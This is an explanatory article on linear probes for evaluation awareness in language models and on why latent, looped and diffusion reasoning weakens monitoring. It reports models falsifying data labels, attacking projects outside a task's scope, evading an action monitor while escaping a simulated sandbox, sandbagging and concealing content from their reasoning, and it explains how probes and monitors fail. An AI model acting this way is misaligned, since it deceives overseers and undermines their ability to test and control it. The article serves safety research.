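# Linear probes for evaluation awareness in models that reason in hidden states

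## What the probes measure and why hidden reasoning changes the task

Evaluation awareness is a language model's internal distinction between a test and real use, whether or not the model mentions it. Researchers call it verbalised evaluation awareness when the model writes in its reasoning or answer that it may be under test. An evaluation-awareness probe is a simple classifier meant to detect both verbalised and unverbalised awareness. It takes numbers from inside the model as it runs and scores how strongly they resemble those typical of a test. Researchers developed these probes on standard transformers, the design behind most language models, and many of the models they used write out their reasoning before they answer. Some newer designs do part of that reasoning in vectors that nobody can read directly, which leaves less text to compare with the probe's scores.

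Evaluation awareness matters because developers use staged tests to infer how a model will behave in real situations, and the inference fails if the model behaves differently when it detects the staging. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings. Considering the question does not mean that the model concluded it was being tested or changed its behavior. But it leaves testers with very few runs that show how the model behaves when the question doesn't come up.

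Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran into this problem with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo, which also had only three days for the work, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports these figures, along with a case where awareness makes a bad result harder to interpret. In AISI's simulated hacking challenges, Astra attacked open-source projects outside the scope of its task, while its reasoning frequently raised the possibility that the whole environment was simulated. AISI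 could not yet tell whether Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, which would make the finding much weaker evidence about real deployments.

### Reading a score off an activation

A transformer handles text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token position it keeps a long vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The values of that vector at a given moment are an activation. A linear probe scores an activation by a weighted sum of its entries:

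score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

Here h is the activation, d is the number of entries in h (thousands in a large model), and w is the list of weights learned from labelled examples. The vector w lies in the same space as the activations and is called the probe direction.

Take an invented model whose activations have three entries, and a probe with weights (2, −1, 0).

| Prompt | Context label | Activation | Score |
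|---|---|---|---|
| A | test | (3, 1, 5) | 5 |
| B | test | (2, 2, 0) | 2 |
| C | deployment | (2, 1, 3) | 3 |
| D | deployment | (1, 1, 4) | 1 |

The usual summary of such a probe is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example (here, a test prompt) above a random negative one (a deployment prompt). Two test prompts, A and B, and two deployment prompts, C and D, form four test-deployment pairs. If A outscores both C and D, and B outscores D but not C, the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect probe would get 1. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, so adding 100 to every score would leave it at 0.75. A probe can therefore rank prompts well on a new model even when the alarm threshold carried over from the old model is useless.

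The "context label" column records how the experimenter classified each prompt, which may differ from how the model treats it. Suppose prompt B is a test so realistic that the model handles it as real use. The low score is then right about the model but disagrees with the label, which lowers the AUROC. A probe can also match the labels perfectly by picking up some quirk of how people write test prompts. A high AUROC therefore shows that the activations separate the two groups of prompts, but other evidence is needed to tell whether that separation reflects evaluation awareness.

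Every probe also has a read site, the place its activations come from. On a standard transformer, the researcher chooses a layer and a token position. Each of the hidden-reasoning designs adds another choice.

### Three designs that reason out of sight

A standard reasoning model picks a token at the end of each pass through its layers, and that token becomes part of its next input. A continuous-thought model skips this step and feeds back a hidden vector, called a latent token. The best-known example is Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The question and final answer are still ordinary text, but the reasoning between them contains no words. Anyone probing such a model has to choose which latent token to read. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka describes one hybrid, a "full-bandwidth transformer" from August 2026, which blends the previous token's final hidden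 state with the newly chosen token, so the model has an unreadable channel alongside its readable text.

Recurrent-depth models, also called looped models, run the same block of layers several times for each token. Each pass feeds its hidden state at that position into the next, and the model outputs a token only after the last pass. According to Raschka, ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs one stack of 48 layers four times, for a total of 192 layer applications. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter research model by Geiping and colleagues, repeats a block of four layers between two opening and two closing layers, and the user can set 8, 32 or 64 repeats. Both models can still write out a chain of thought, since looping only adds computation before each token. Probing a looped model also requires choosing the iteration, meaning which pass through the repeated block to read.

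A diffusion language model starts from a sequence of blanks or noise and fills in or revises many positions at once over a series of denoising steps, instead of writing from left to right. Each step produces a partly finished draft that the next step works from. Someone who logs the drafts can read the words in them, though the end of a sentence may appear before its beginning, and some models overwrite words they had already placed. The computation inside each step stays hidden, as do any vectors or probabilities passed along with the draft. To probe such a model, researchers must choose a denoising step as well as a layer and a position, and at early steps many positions hold no word yet.

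### What the written reasoning was good for

On a standard reasoning model, a researcher can mark the transcripts where the model wrote that it might be under test, then check whether the probe scores them higher than the rest. Agreement is some reassurance that the probe has found more than the style of the prompts. Disagreements are harder to interpret, because a high score on a transcript that doesn't mention testing may be unverbalised awareness, which the probe is meant to find, or a false alarm.

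Written reasoning is an imperfect check on a probe because, as Raschka points out, nothing guarantees that a reasoning trace faithfully describes what happens inside the model. A trace that doesn't mention testing is especially hard to interpret. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5, and that OpenAI had cautioned against taking the drop as good news. A model may have become worse at recognising tests, or it may recognise them just as often without saying so. Imperfect traces are still much better than none. IAPS's policy analysis *Evaluation Awareness* says that much of what is known about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) comes from reading them, and warns that a move to architectures without readable reasoning could hobble testing for both sandbagging and evaluation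 awareness.

How far researchers can check a probe against written reasoning depends on the model's design. During a run of latent tokens there is no written reasoning, so they have only the prompt, the answer and the behaviour. A recurrent-depth model may still write a chain of thought, but it does more computation between one written token and the next, so the check covers less of the reasoning. Diffusion models produce drafts that researchers can inspect. A remark about being tested could appear in an early draft and be gone from the final text, so a researcher who kept only the finished output would miss it.

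Other internal measurements can partly replace the text. Anthropic, for example, has an investigator with interpretability tools review its audit transcripts, and a judge scores each one from 1 to 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts and 36% of Claude Opus 5.5 transcripts scored 6 or higher, the band where internal readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. This method is more elaborate than a linear probe, but cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how the awareness changed the behaviour, or by how much.

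### GPT-6 Astra

Hidden reasoning was a fairly academic worry until September 2026, when it became a concern about a product with a very large number of users. About two days before OpenAI released Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that had improved the model's performance would also make it reveal less of its "thinking". In Fortune, Kahn's (2026) *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* reported that OpenAI had used the technique, recurrent depth, in part of the model's architecture, and that part of Astra's reasoning was therefore not expressed in natural language. OpenAI has not published the architecture. Raschka thinks it "highly likely" that Astra uses some form of looping but treats the reporting as unconfirmed.

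Independently of the press reports, OpenAI measured Astra's monitorability, which AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines as the extent to which monitors can catch a system. On launch day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra's monitorability had decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol, and that developers needed ways of auditing alignment that go beyond the chain of thought. In the tests described in the system card, a second model read Astra's reasoning and tried to work out what Astra had done. It did worse than it had with Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap came from Astra writing shorter chains that left out the evidence, including more chains that were empty or nearly empty.

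The system card's evidence on evaluation awareness is limited to what the model verbalises. OpenAI tracks metagaming, which it defines as reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the task scenario. It treats this as a broader category than evaluation awareness because measuring it does not require deciding whether the model believes it is being tested or deployed. A monitor model looks for metagaming in the chain of thought, and six days after release OpenAI revised the section to stress that it was measuring only verbalised metagaming. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks from its internal coding traffic. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, against 2.8% for Sol. After OpenAI dropped every task where either model had verbalised awareness, Astra still drew about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. This filter cannot remove tasks where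 a model was aware but did not verbalise it, and a working probe would be the natural way to find those.

AISI's testing suggests that the problem extends beyond one company. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the institute's technical report, concluded that many of the properties that monitoring relies on were weakening, some faster than they had expected. By 凤凰网科技's account, Astra solved maths problems without any written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning on request, although they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. And when AISI had models try to break out of a weakly protected simulated sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 actually made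 succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions. Earlier models had stayed below 15%. (The 45% leaves out the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, and AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off.)

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, rejected the idea that recurrence caused the fall in Astra's monitorability. In a statement that Raschka quotes, Pachocki wrote that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", and that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting weaker "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Kahn adds that Pachocki and colleagues said they had limited the looping so that the reasoning would stay legible. In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain a rise in controllability, which is Astra's ability to shape its own chain of thought when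 told to. That claim does not rule out that architecture played a part in the loss of monitorability.

The critics have different complaints. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote before Pachocki's reply that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the move "potentially reckless", noting that investigators had relied on chains of thought to reconstruct how OpenAI models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July. Several experts told Kahn they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because competitors might copy the technique and take it further. A LessWrong post, *astra is hard to monitor*, praises OpenAI's statements but says they seem to downplay how much monitorability has been lost.

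Raschka largely agrees with OpenAI on the causal question. More capable models need fewer tokens to solve the same problem, with or without loops. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller sibling of Sol, uses 80% more tokens than Sol at similar performance, and nobody concludes from this that Sol is much less interpretable. This argument explains most of what OpenAI measured, because the gap between Astra and Sol narrows when their chains of thought are the same length. But in two of the test environments, one about destructive actions and one about a patient's opinion slipped into a health query, Astra remained harder to monitor even at longer matched lengths. The planted information shifted its answers, while its reasoning gave a rationale that seemed independent of that information. This remaining difference is not specific evidence that looping is the cause. Testing that would require two versions of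 the model trained alike except for the loop, and nobody has published such a comparison. Under either explanation, a short or empty chain of thought leaves little to check a probe against.

### Opaque serial depth

Pachocki's "factor of two" refers to a quantity that outsiders can define and, for open models, compute. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind proposed it in 2026 and called it opaque serial depth. If the model's computation is drawn as a graph, with each operation feeding later ones, opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that never passes through a point a human could interpret. It limits how much step-by-step work the model can do without writing anything down.

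The definition leaves open what counts as interpretable. The safety group Redwood Research has proposed a fairly permissive standard. A point qualifies if it outputs ordinary tokens, if pre-training on human-readable material gave those tokens their meaning, and if nobody has since modified the model to use them as a code for something else. For a standard transformer, Redwood's approximation is:

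depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ context length⌉ + 17)

The width is the number of entries in the residual stream, and the brackets mean rounding up. In a made-up model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86, so the depth is 5,160. The depth stays the same however long the model reasons in writing, because every written token ends the path. Running all 60 layers twice per token doubles the depth to 10,320, the same as 120 ordinary layers. If the model instead passes through 100 latent tokens before it answers, the depth is 516,000. By Redwood's count, no open-source model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000.

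Given these numbers, people can accept Pachocki's statement and still disagree about whether it is reassuring. A looped model with a depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's is far from the continuous-thought range. But depth has barely grown in open models in recent years, and Redwood estimates that even doubling it through loops would equal years of the usual scaling. Redwood says the evidence on why Astra is less monitorable is unclear but consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

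For diffusion models, the answer depends on what each denoising step passes to the next. By Redwood's criteria, passing only ordinary sampled words would plausibly break the path, while also passing hidden vectors or blended word embeddings would lengthen it. Redwood acknowledges that the measure is fixed by the architecture and ignores most effects of later training, so a model whose written reasoning has decayed into gibberish would keep its low score. The measure also describes what a model could do unseen, which may be far more than it does.

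### How much direct evidence exists

By December 2026, nobody had published an evaluation-awareness probe trained on a continuous-thought, recurrent-depth or diffusion language model, though unpublished ones may exist. OpenAI says it is investigating alternatives to chain-of-thought monitoring, including activation monitoring, the family of methods that linear probes belong to. If the reports about Astra are right, OpenAI has a recurrent-depth model to try these methods on. The information it has released about Astra's awareness of tests comes from the model's written reasoning.

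The available evidence is therefore indirect. Researchers have probed standard transformers for evaluation awareness, but success there does not show whether the same probes would work on a different architecture. They have also probed hidden-reasoning models for other properties, such as whether an intermediate result is correct. Good results there show that a linear probe can read some information from a latent token or a loop iteration, but a model may store awareness of a test quite differently from an intermediate result in arithmetic.

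## Building the probe on a standard transformer

To build an evaluation-awareness probe, researchers start with two sets of prompts, one that looks like a test and one that looks like real use. They run both sets through the model, find a direction in activation space that separates them, and choose a cut-off score. Most find the direction by difference of means, subtracting the average activation on the real-use prompts from the average on the test prompts.

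### From prompt pairs to a score

The prompts usually come in pairs that differ as little as possible apart from the context. In a set of 16 pairs from Hua and colleagues (2025), one prompt has "You are talking to a real user" where its partner has "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Features that the partners share, such as topic and length, mostly cancel in the subtraction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used these pairs on six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters.

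The researcher runs every prompt through the model and saves the residual stream at each layer. Write h(x, ℓ, t) for the activation that prompt x produces at layer ℓ and token t. With n pairs, the difference of means is:

w(ℓ) = (1/n) × Σᵢ [h(testᵢ, ℓ, t) − h(deploymentᵢ, ℓ, t)]

Dividing w(ℓ) by its own length gives a direction of length 1, u(ℓ). The entries of u(ℓ) serve as the probe's weights, so a new prompt scores:

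s(x) = u(ℓ) · h(x, ℓ, t)

Some researchers instead score all T tokens of the prompt and take the average, a version that *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses as a baseline:

s(x) = (1/T) × Σₜ u(ℓ) · h(x, ℓ, t)

With this sign convention, higher scores are more test-like. Heidari and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so a high score in their paper indicates deployment.

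In the invented model with three-entry activations, the test prompts gave (3, 1, 5) and (2, 2, 0), and the deployment prompts gave (2, 1, 3) and (1, 1, 4). The averages are (2.5, 1.5, 2.5) for test and (1.5, 1, 3.5) for deployment, so w is (1, 0.5, −1). Its length is 1.5, so u is (2/3, 1/3, −2/3). The test prompts then score −1 and 2, and the deployment prompts score −1/3 and −5/3. The test prompt scores higher in three of the four test-deployment pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

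The third entry causes the mistake. It varies widely within each group, and with only two examples per group, the gap between its averages is probably due to chance. The weights (1, 1, 0) leave it out and separate the prompts perfectly, with scores of 4 and 4 against 3 and 2. Logistic regression can find weights like these because it adjusts them to classify the individual examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that this can give better separation when the averages are a poor guide to where the two groups differ. But logistic regression also overfits easily. Sixteen pairs give 32 activations with thousands of entries each, and logistic regression can separate 32 such points under almost any labelling, including a random one. Difference of means is much less able to fit arbitrary labels, so it is a sensible default for small data sets.

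### Choosing the layer, token and threshold

Researchers normally build a probe at every layer and keep the one with the highest AUROC. They should make that choice using different data from the final test. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes a sweep of all 32 layers of a model that used only the training set. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation, building each probe on four fifths of the pairs and scoring it on the rest, and they kept both halves of each pair in the same fold.

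Choosing a layer on a separate validation set can still give a bad layer. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared ten lie-detection probes on Llama 3.3 70B. For two of them, the usual validation step picked layers 4 and 5, where the probes were close to useless on most other evaluations. The paper instead used layers 22 and 36, chosen using role-play data.

Probes often read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. In a standard transformer, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so only the last token has access to the whole prompt. A probe built for one position may fail at another. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) tested this with probes for whether an answer is true. Moving the probes to a different token worked on Gemma-2-2b-it, where a small neural network did better than the linear probes. After the same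 change, the probes performed near chance on Llama-3.2-3b, and none gave a significant result on Qwen-2.5-3b.

Position also matters when probing for evaluation awareness. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a § sign in its answer when it recognises a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They tried to predict the sign with 10 probes at 11 positions. The best position was just before the reasoning began, where the strongest probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four data sets. On WildChat, a collection of real user chats, that probe scored 0.794 just before the reasoning and 0.640 at its start. Probes from contrastive prompts, including one from Hua and colleagues' 16 pairs, did much worse, with medians between 0.45 and 0.56. The strongest probe was also a difference of means,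 but it was trained on reasoning traces that a judge model had sorted by whether the original Qwen mentioned being tested.

To turn scores into yes-or-no answers, the researcher needs a threshold. A common method is to maximise Youden's J:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Sensitivity is the share of positive examples that the probe flags, and specificity is the share of negative examples that it does not flag. A coin toss has a J of 0 and a perfect classifier has a J of 1.

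Heidari and colleagues used separate data for most of these steps. They computed the direction from the 16 pairs and set the threshold using WildChat prompts and two benchmarks, GSM8K (school maths problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). They then tested how well the probe separated new WildChat prompts from prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark. The best layer had an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models, though in Nemotron only the earliest layers did. Random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer. The peak scores are probably a little too high because the best layer was chosen using the test prompts.

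### Llama-3.3-70B and the 480 probes

Much of the later work borrows its set-up from Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 80 layers, and built directions from five data sets:

- Simple Contrastive: 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", with Yes and No as the options.
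- The Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a 2024 benchmark of what models know about their own circumstances: 280 items asking whether a prompt comes from testing or deployment.
- Theory of Mind vs ShareGPT: 538 items asking the model to pick out a textbook puzzle from a real user request.
- Truthful Statements: 612 ordinary true-or-false questions.
- Ambiguous Statements: 157 items telling the model to choose one of two unrelated statements if it is being tested and the other if it is deployed.

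Nguyen and colleagues used SAD in two ways, once contrasting right with wrong answers and once contrasting "testing" with "deployment", which made six training sets. They trained one probe per set at each of 80 layers, for a total of 480. The two prompts in each training pair contain the same question and differ only in the answer written in for the model. They took the activation from that answer token, but to score a new prompt they averaged over all its tokens.

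For each training set, Nguyen and colleagues kept the probe from the layer with the highest AUROC on a 400-prompt part of SAD. The best probe, trained on right and wrong SAD answers, reached 0.829 at layer 24. Simple Contrastive reached 0.816 at layer 23, and the weakest of the six selected probes reached 0.642 at layer 71. They continued with Simple Contrastive because it generalized best to other data. On the SAD prompts, it clearly beat a random direction at the same layer (0.517), prompt length (0.584) and a count of special characters (0.598).

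These AUROCs are somewhat inflated because each layer was chosen and scored on the same 400 prompts. With 200 prompts of each kind, the AUROC of an uninformative score varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.03. As a rough limit on the inflation, the best of 80 such scores would average about 0.57 if they were independent, and less in practice because neighbouring layers are so similar. Luck in choosing a layer therefore can't account for 0.816. The random direction's AUROC of 0.517 wasn't selected as the best of several layers, though, so it is a slightly low baseline.

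Studies in other areas have measured this inflation. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found that, for models of brain recordings, choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. For probes of spelling knowledge in language models, *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found an average effect of only 0.001 to 0.019 in accuracy, depending on the task. Inflation of this size would not overturn Nguyen and colleagues' main result, but it is enough to make the gap between 0.829 and 0.816 meaningless. The 0.829 probe also had the advantage that its 280 training items came from the same part of SAD.

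I find two of the other comparisons more worrying.

The Truthful Statements probe was trained only on true and false statements, none about testing, and still reached 0.795. A "contextless" probe, trained only on the difference between answering Yes and answering No, reached 0.682. Much of what separates the SAD prompts may therefore have little to do with awareness of being tested. Prompt format is one possible explanation. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found that probes like these respond overwhelmingly to the structured format of benchmarks.

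Nguyen and colleagues also set the threshold on SAD and applied it unchanged to everything else. Their poster, *Probing and Steering LLM Evaluation Awareness*, reports a threshold of 0.103, with a sensitivity of 0.69 and a specificity of 0.86, so J is 0.55. In the paper, test-like prompts score below the threshold, which suggests that deployment is the positive class. If so, the probe correctly classifies 86% of tests but mislabels 31% of deployment prompts as tests, far too many for the live monitoring they propose.

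Simple Contrastive transferred best across three benchmarks and two collections of ordinary requests. Nguyen and colleagues then ran it on four sets of deception tests:

| Data set | Prompts | Content | Classified as test-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Liar | 270 | Short scenarios that reward lying | 37% |
| Roleplaying | 371 | A character with a reason to lie | 81% |
| Sandbagging | 1,000 | Instructions to underperform on purpose | 94% |
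| Insider Trading | 1,494 | Transcripts of a trader hiding a tip-off | 100% |

Nguyen and colleagues concluded that current deception tests may already look artificial to models. That may well be true, but all four sets consist of tests, so a probe that reacted only to long, structured prompts could produce similar numbers. When they looked at individual prompts, those the probe classified as tests often had more formatting, and it tended to misclassify real users' maths questions as tests. The 37% for AI Liar is also barely above the probe's apparent 31% false-alarm rate on SAD.

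Nguyen and colleagues' steering experiment gave the probe little support. They told Llama to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, then steered with the probe direction to see whether its accuracy would recover, but this had minimal effect. They also tried a feature from a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many directions, each more specific than the probe's. Steering against a feature for deliberately misrepresenting one's abilities raised accuracy from 15.6% to 26.2%, compared with 58.6% when Llama answered honestly. Adding a sentence to the prompt worked better than either kind of steering. They suspect that Llama does not use its representation of being tested when it underperforms on these questions. This is plausible, because the prompt had told it to underperform, so it did not need to work out whether it was in a test.

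### Does the signal grow with model size?

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary, Su and colleagues applied the Simple Contrastive recipe to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they took the best layer on SAD and plotted how far its AUROC was from 0.5 in either direction. They reported that this distance follows a power law, so each doubling of model size multiplies it by roughly the same factor. The best layers were mostly in the early to middle part of the network.

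Measuring distance from 0.5 in either direction makes an AUROC of 0.3 as good as 0.7. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, explains that the direction comes from answer tokens while the score averages over the whole prompt, so a high score does not necessarily mean "test". But the method also rewards chance deviations both above and below 0.5, and larger models usually have more layers to choose from, which could create some upward trend by itself. *Character Information in Language Models* dealt with a similar problem by probing 12 layers in every model and choosing among them on held-out data, and its scaling results held. Chaudhary and colleagues did not report a similar check.

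They also left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, because they thought Qwen had probably seen benchmark data in training. Gemma-3-27B, which they kept, was also an outlier. For GPT-OSS-20B, changing the chat template (the formatting that wraps each message) changed the peak substantially, so the same model can appear at different points on the plot.

Manek repeated the method on 11 models, including Qwen, after two checks showed no sign that the models had memorised the SAD prompts. Depth in the table runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the last layer. The final column gives each model's accuracy when Manek asked it directly whether a prompt came from an evaluation or deployment.

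| Model | Size (billions) | Peak AUROC | Depth of peak | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 0.330 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 | 0.960 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.792 | 0.970 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.690 | 0.560 | 0.590 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.754 | 0.021 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.730 | 0.031 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 0.885 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 | 0.976 | 0.610 |
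| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 | 0.304 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 0.375 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.694 | 0.430 | 0.515 |

Qwen's AUROC goes up, down and up again as the models get larger, Gemma's falls steadily, and the highest value belongs to a model with one billion parameters, so these results don't follow a power law. The two studies share only Qwen 2.5 models, and both find that the signal in that series does not grow steadily with size. The dispute is therefore partly about whether Chaudhary and colleagues were right to exclude Qwen. The Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 results give further reason to doubt a general law, although two or three sizes per family is weak evidence.

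Manek also finds that the best layer for probing is late in the smaller Qwen and Gemma models and early in the larger ones, with Qwen 0.5B as an exception. Llama 3.2 shows no such shift. Manek tentatively suggests that larger models represent the distinction more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt, which makes it readable in earlier layers.

The result for Qwen 14B suggests only that SAD's test and deployment prompts use different words. A depth of 0.021 in a 48-layer model is the first layer, and Manek reads each layer before its attention step, the operation that lets tokens use information from one another. If the layers are numbered as Manek describes, each activation there reflects a single token without its context, so the averaged score depends only on which tokens the prompt contains and how often. The AUROC of 0.754 would then not be evidence that the model has recognised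 a test.

### Where hidden reasoning breaks the recipe

The formulas identify an activation by its layer and its token, which works on a standard transformer because each token passes through each layer once, in a fixed order. In a recurrent-depth model, the same layer produces a new activation at every iteration. Ouro produces 192 activations per token, but the formulas can distinguish only 48. A researcher could number the activations from 1 to 192, but activations 12 and 60 would then come from the same layer on different iterations, and one direction may not work for both.

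Relative depth is also ambiguous in Huginn because the user sets the number of repeats. The model performs 36 layer applications per token with 8 repeats and 260 with 64, so a depth of 0.3 falls in the third iteration in the first case and the nineteenth in the second. A report that the best layer is 30% of the way through would have to include the number of repeats.

A continuous-thought model still reads its prompt from left to right, so the last prompt token remains available and the standard recipe should run there without changes. But the probe reads that token before any latent reasoning takes place, so if the model works out partway through its reasoning that it is in a test, the probe will miss it. With written reasoning, a researcher can find the sentence where the suspicion first appears and read the activations around it. Latent reasoning has no sentences to search. Donnelly and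 colleagues' method for building their strongest probe won't work either, because it relied on reasoning traces that mention being tested.

Most diffusion language models let every position attend to every other, including later ones, so there is no particular reason to expect the last prompt token to summarise the context better than the first. If the model also recomputes the prompt alongside each new draft, the same prompt token has a different activation at every denoising step. Averaging over all positions doesn't avoid the problem, because many of them are blank early in the process.

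Having more read sites gives researchers more chances to find a good score by luck. A diffusion model with 32 layers and 64 denoising steps has 2,048 read sites at a single token position. If all of them were uninformative and independent, the best would still average an AUROC of about 0.60 on 400 evenly split prompts, only slightly above the 0.57 for 80 layers. On 40 prompts, it would average about 0.8, close to what Nguyen and colleagues reported for a probe that works. Real read sites are correlated, which reduces the effect, but researchers who choose a read site and report its AUROC on the same small set of prompts could easily mistake luck for a signal.

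## Separating awareness of a test from the look of a test prompt

Benchmark questions tend to have lettered options, fixed headings and a neutral tone, while a chatbot user may send half a sentence with a typo in it. A probe trained to tell the two apart can therefore score perfectly by detecting the layout alone.

The 400 SAD prompts that most of this literature uses for scoring have this problem. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) trained a bag-of-words classifier on them, which uses only the words in a prompt and how often each appears. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.993. "Choice" and "choices" predicted a test, while "write" and "message" predicted deployment. Nguyen and colleagues had compared their probe's score of 0.816 with prompt length and special characters, but not with the words. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because Noël's classifier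 was trained on SAD's own labels and Nguyen and colleagues' chosen probe was not. Still, Noël's result shows that a high score on these prompts is weak evidence that a probe detects anything beyond surface form.

### Crossing format with context

The March 2026 paper *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* tested this directly, using evaluation-awareness probes on a standard transformer, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Devbunova built four groups of prompts, covering tests and deployment in both benchmark and casual formats. The benchmark-format tests came from GSM8K, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and ARC (school science). The casual deployment prompts were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of user chats. For the benchmark-format deployment prompts, another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote ShareGPT queries as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The casual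 tests were the first lines of dialogues in MuTual, a benchmark of conversational reasoning.

A probe could have separated benchmark prompts from ShareGPT messages by length, since the median benchmark prompt had 248 characters and the median ShareGPT message had 113. Devbunova sampled the ShareGPT messages to match the benchmark lengths, which left 1,076 prompts in each of those two groups. The probes were logistic regressions on the last token's activation. The standard probe was trained only on the usual contrast between benchmark tests and casual deployment. A "paired" probe was trained on all four groups, with a fifth of the data held back for testing. The table gives the share of prompts each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

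| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe is about 99% accurate on the two groups it was trained on, but 51% accurate, or about chance, when all four groups are weighted equally. At all five layers in the published table, it misclassified between 94.3% and 94.6% of benchmark-format deployment prompts as evaluation.

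When DeepSeek rewrote the user messages in a formal, academic tone but kept them free-form, the probe classified almost none as evaluation, so it was not responding to formal language. Some of the multiple-choice rewrites also included answers, which might have revealed that they were not real tests. Removing those answers raised the share classified as evaluation from 55–70% to 94–95%.

A model could infer from four lettered options that it is being tested. The probe's 94.5% would then partly reflect the model's awareness of being tested, whatever the context label. The probe would still be a poor tool for the tests that matter most, because they imitate real use and don't have lettered options.

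The paired probe fixes the format problem, but it's less clear what it learned instead. Every deployment prompt still came originally from ShareGPT and every test prompt from a benchmark, so a difference in topic would be enough to tell them apart. The held-out prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts, and Devbunova reports no bag-of-words score for that split. The casual tests are also a strange category, because a single opening line from a MuTual dialogue gives a reader very little reason to suspect a test.

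Both probes then failed on new data. Devbunova ran them on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse, and neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. Nguyen and colleagues' probe had flagged between 81% and 100% of the prompts in three of their four deception sets. Differences in models and training data may contribute to this gap, but format would explain both results, because the deception sets contain long scripted scenarios and transcripts, while AdvBench and most of HarmBench consist of short, free-form requests. The zeros may also be correct, if the model did not recognize these requests as tests. Donnelly and colleagues' model organism put its marker on 99.7% of MMLU answers but only 5% of HarmBench answers.

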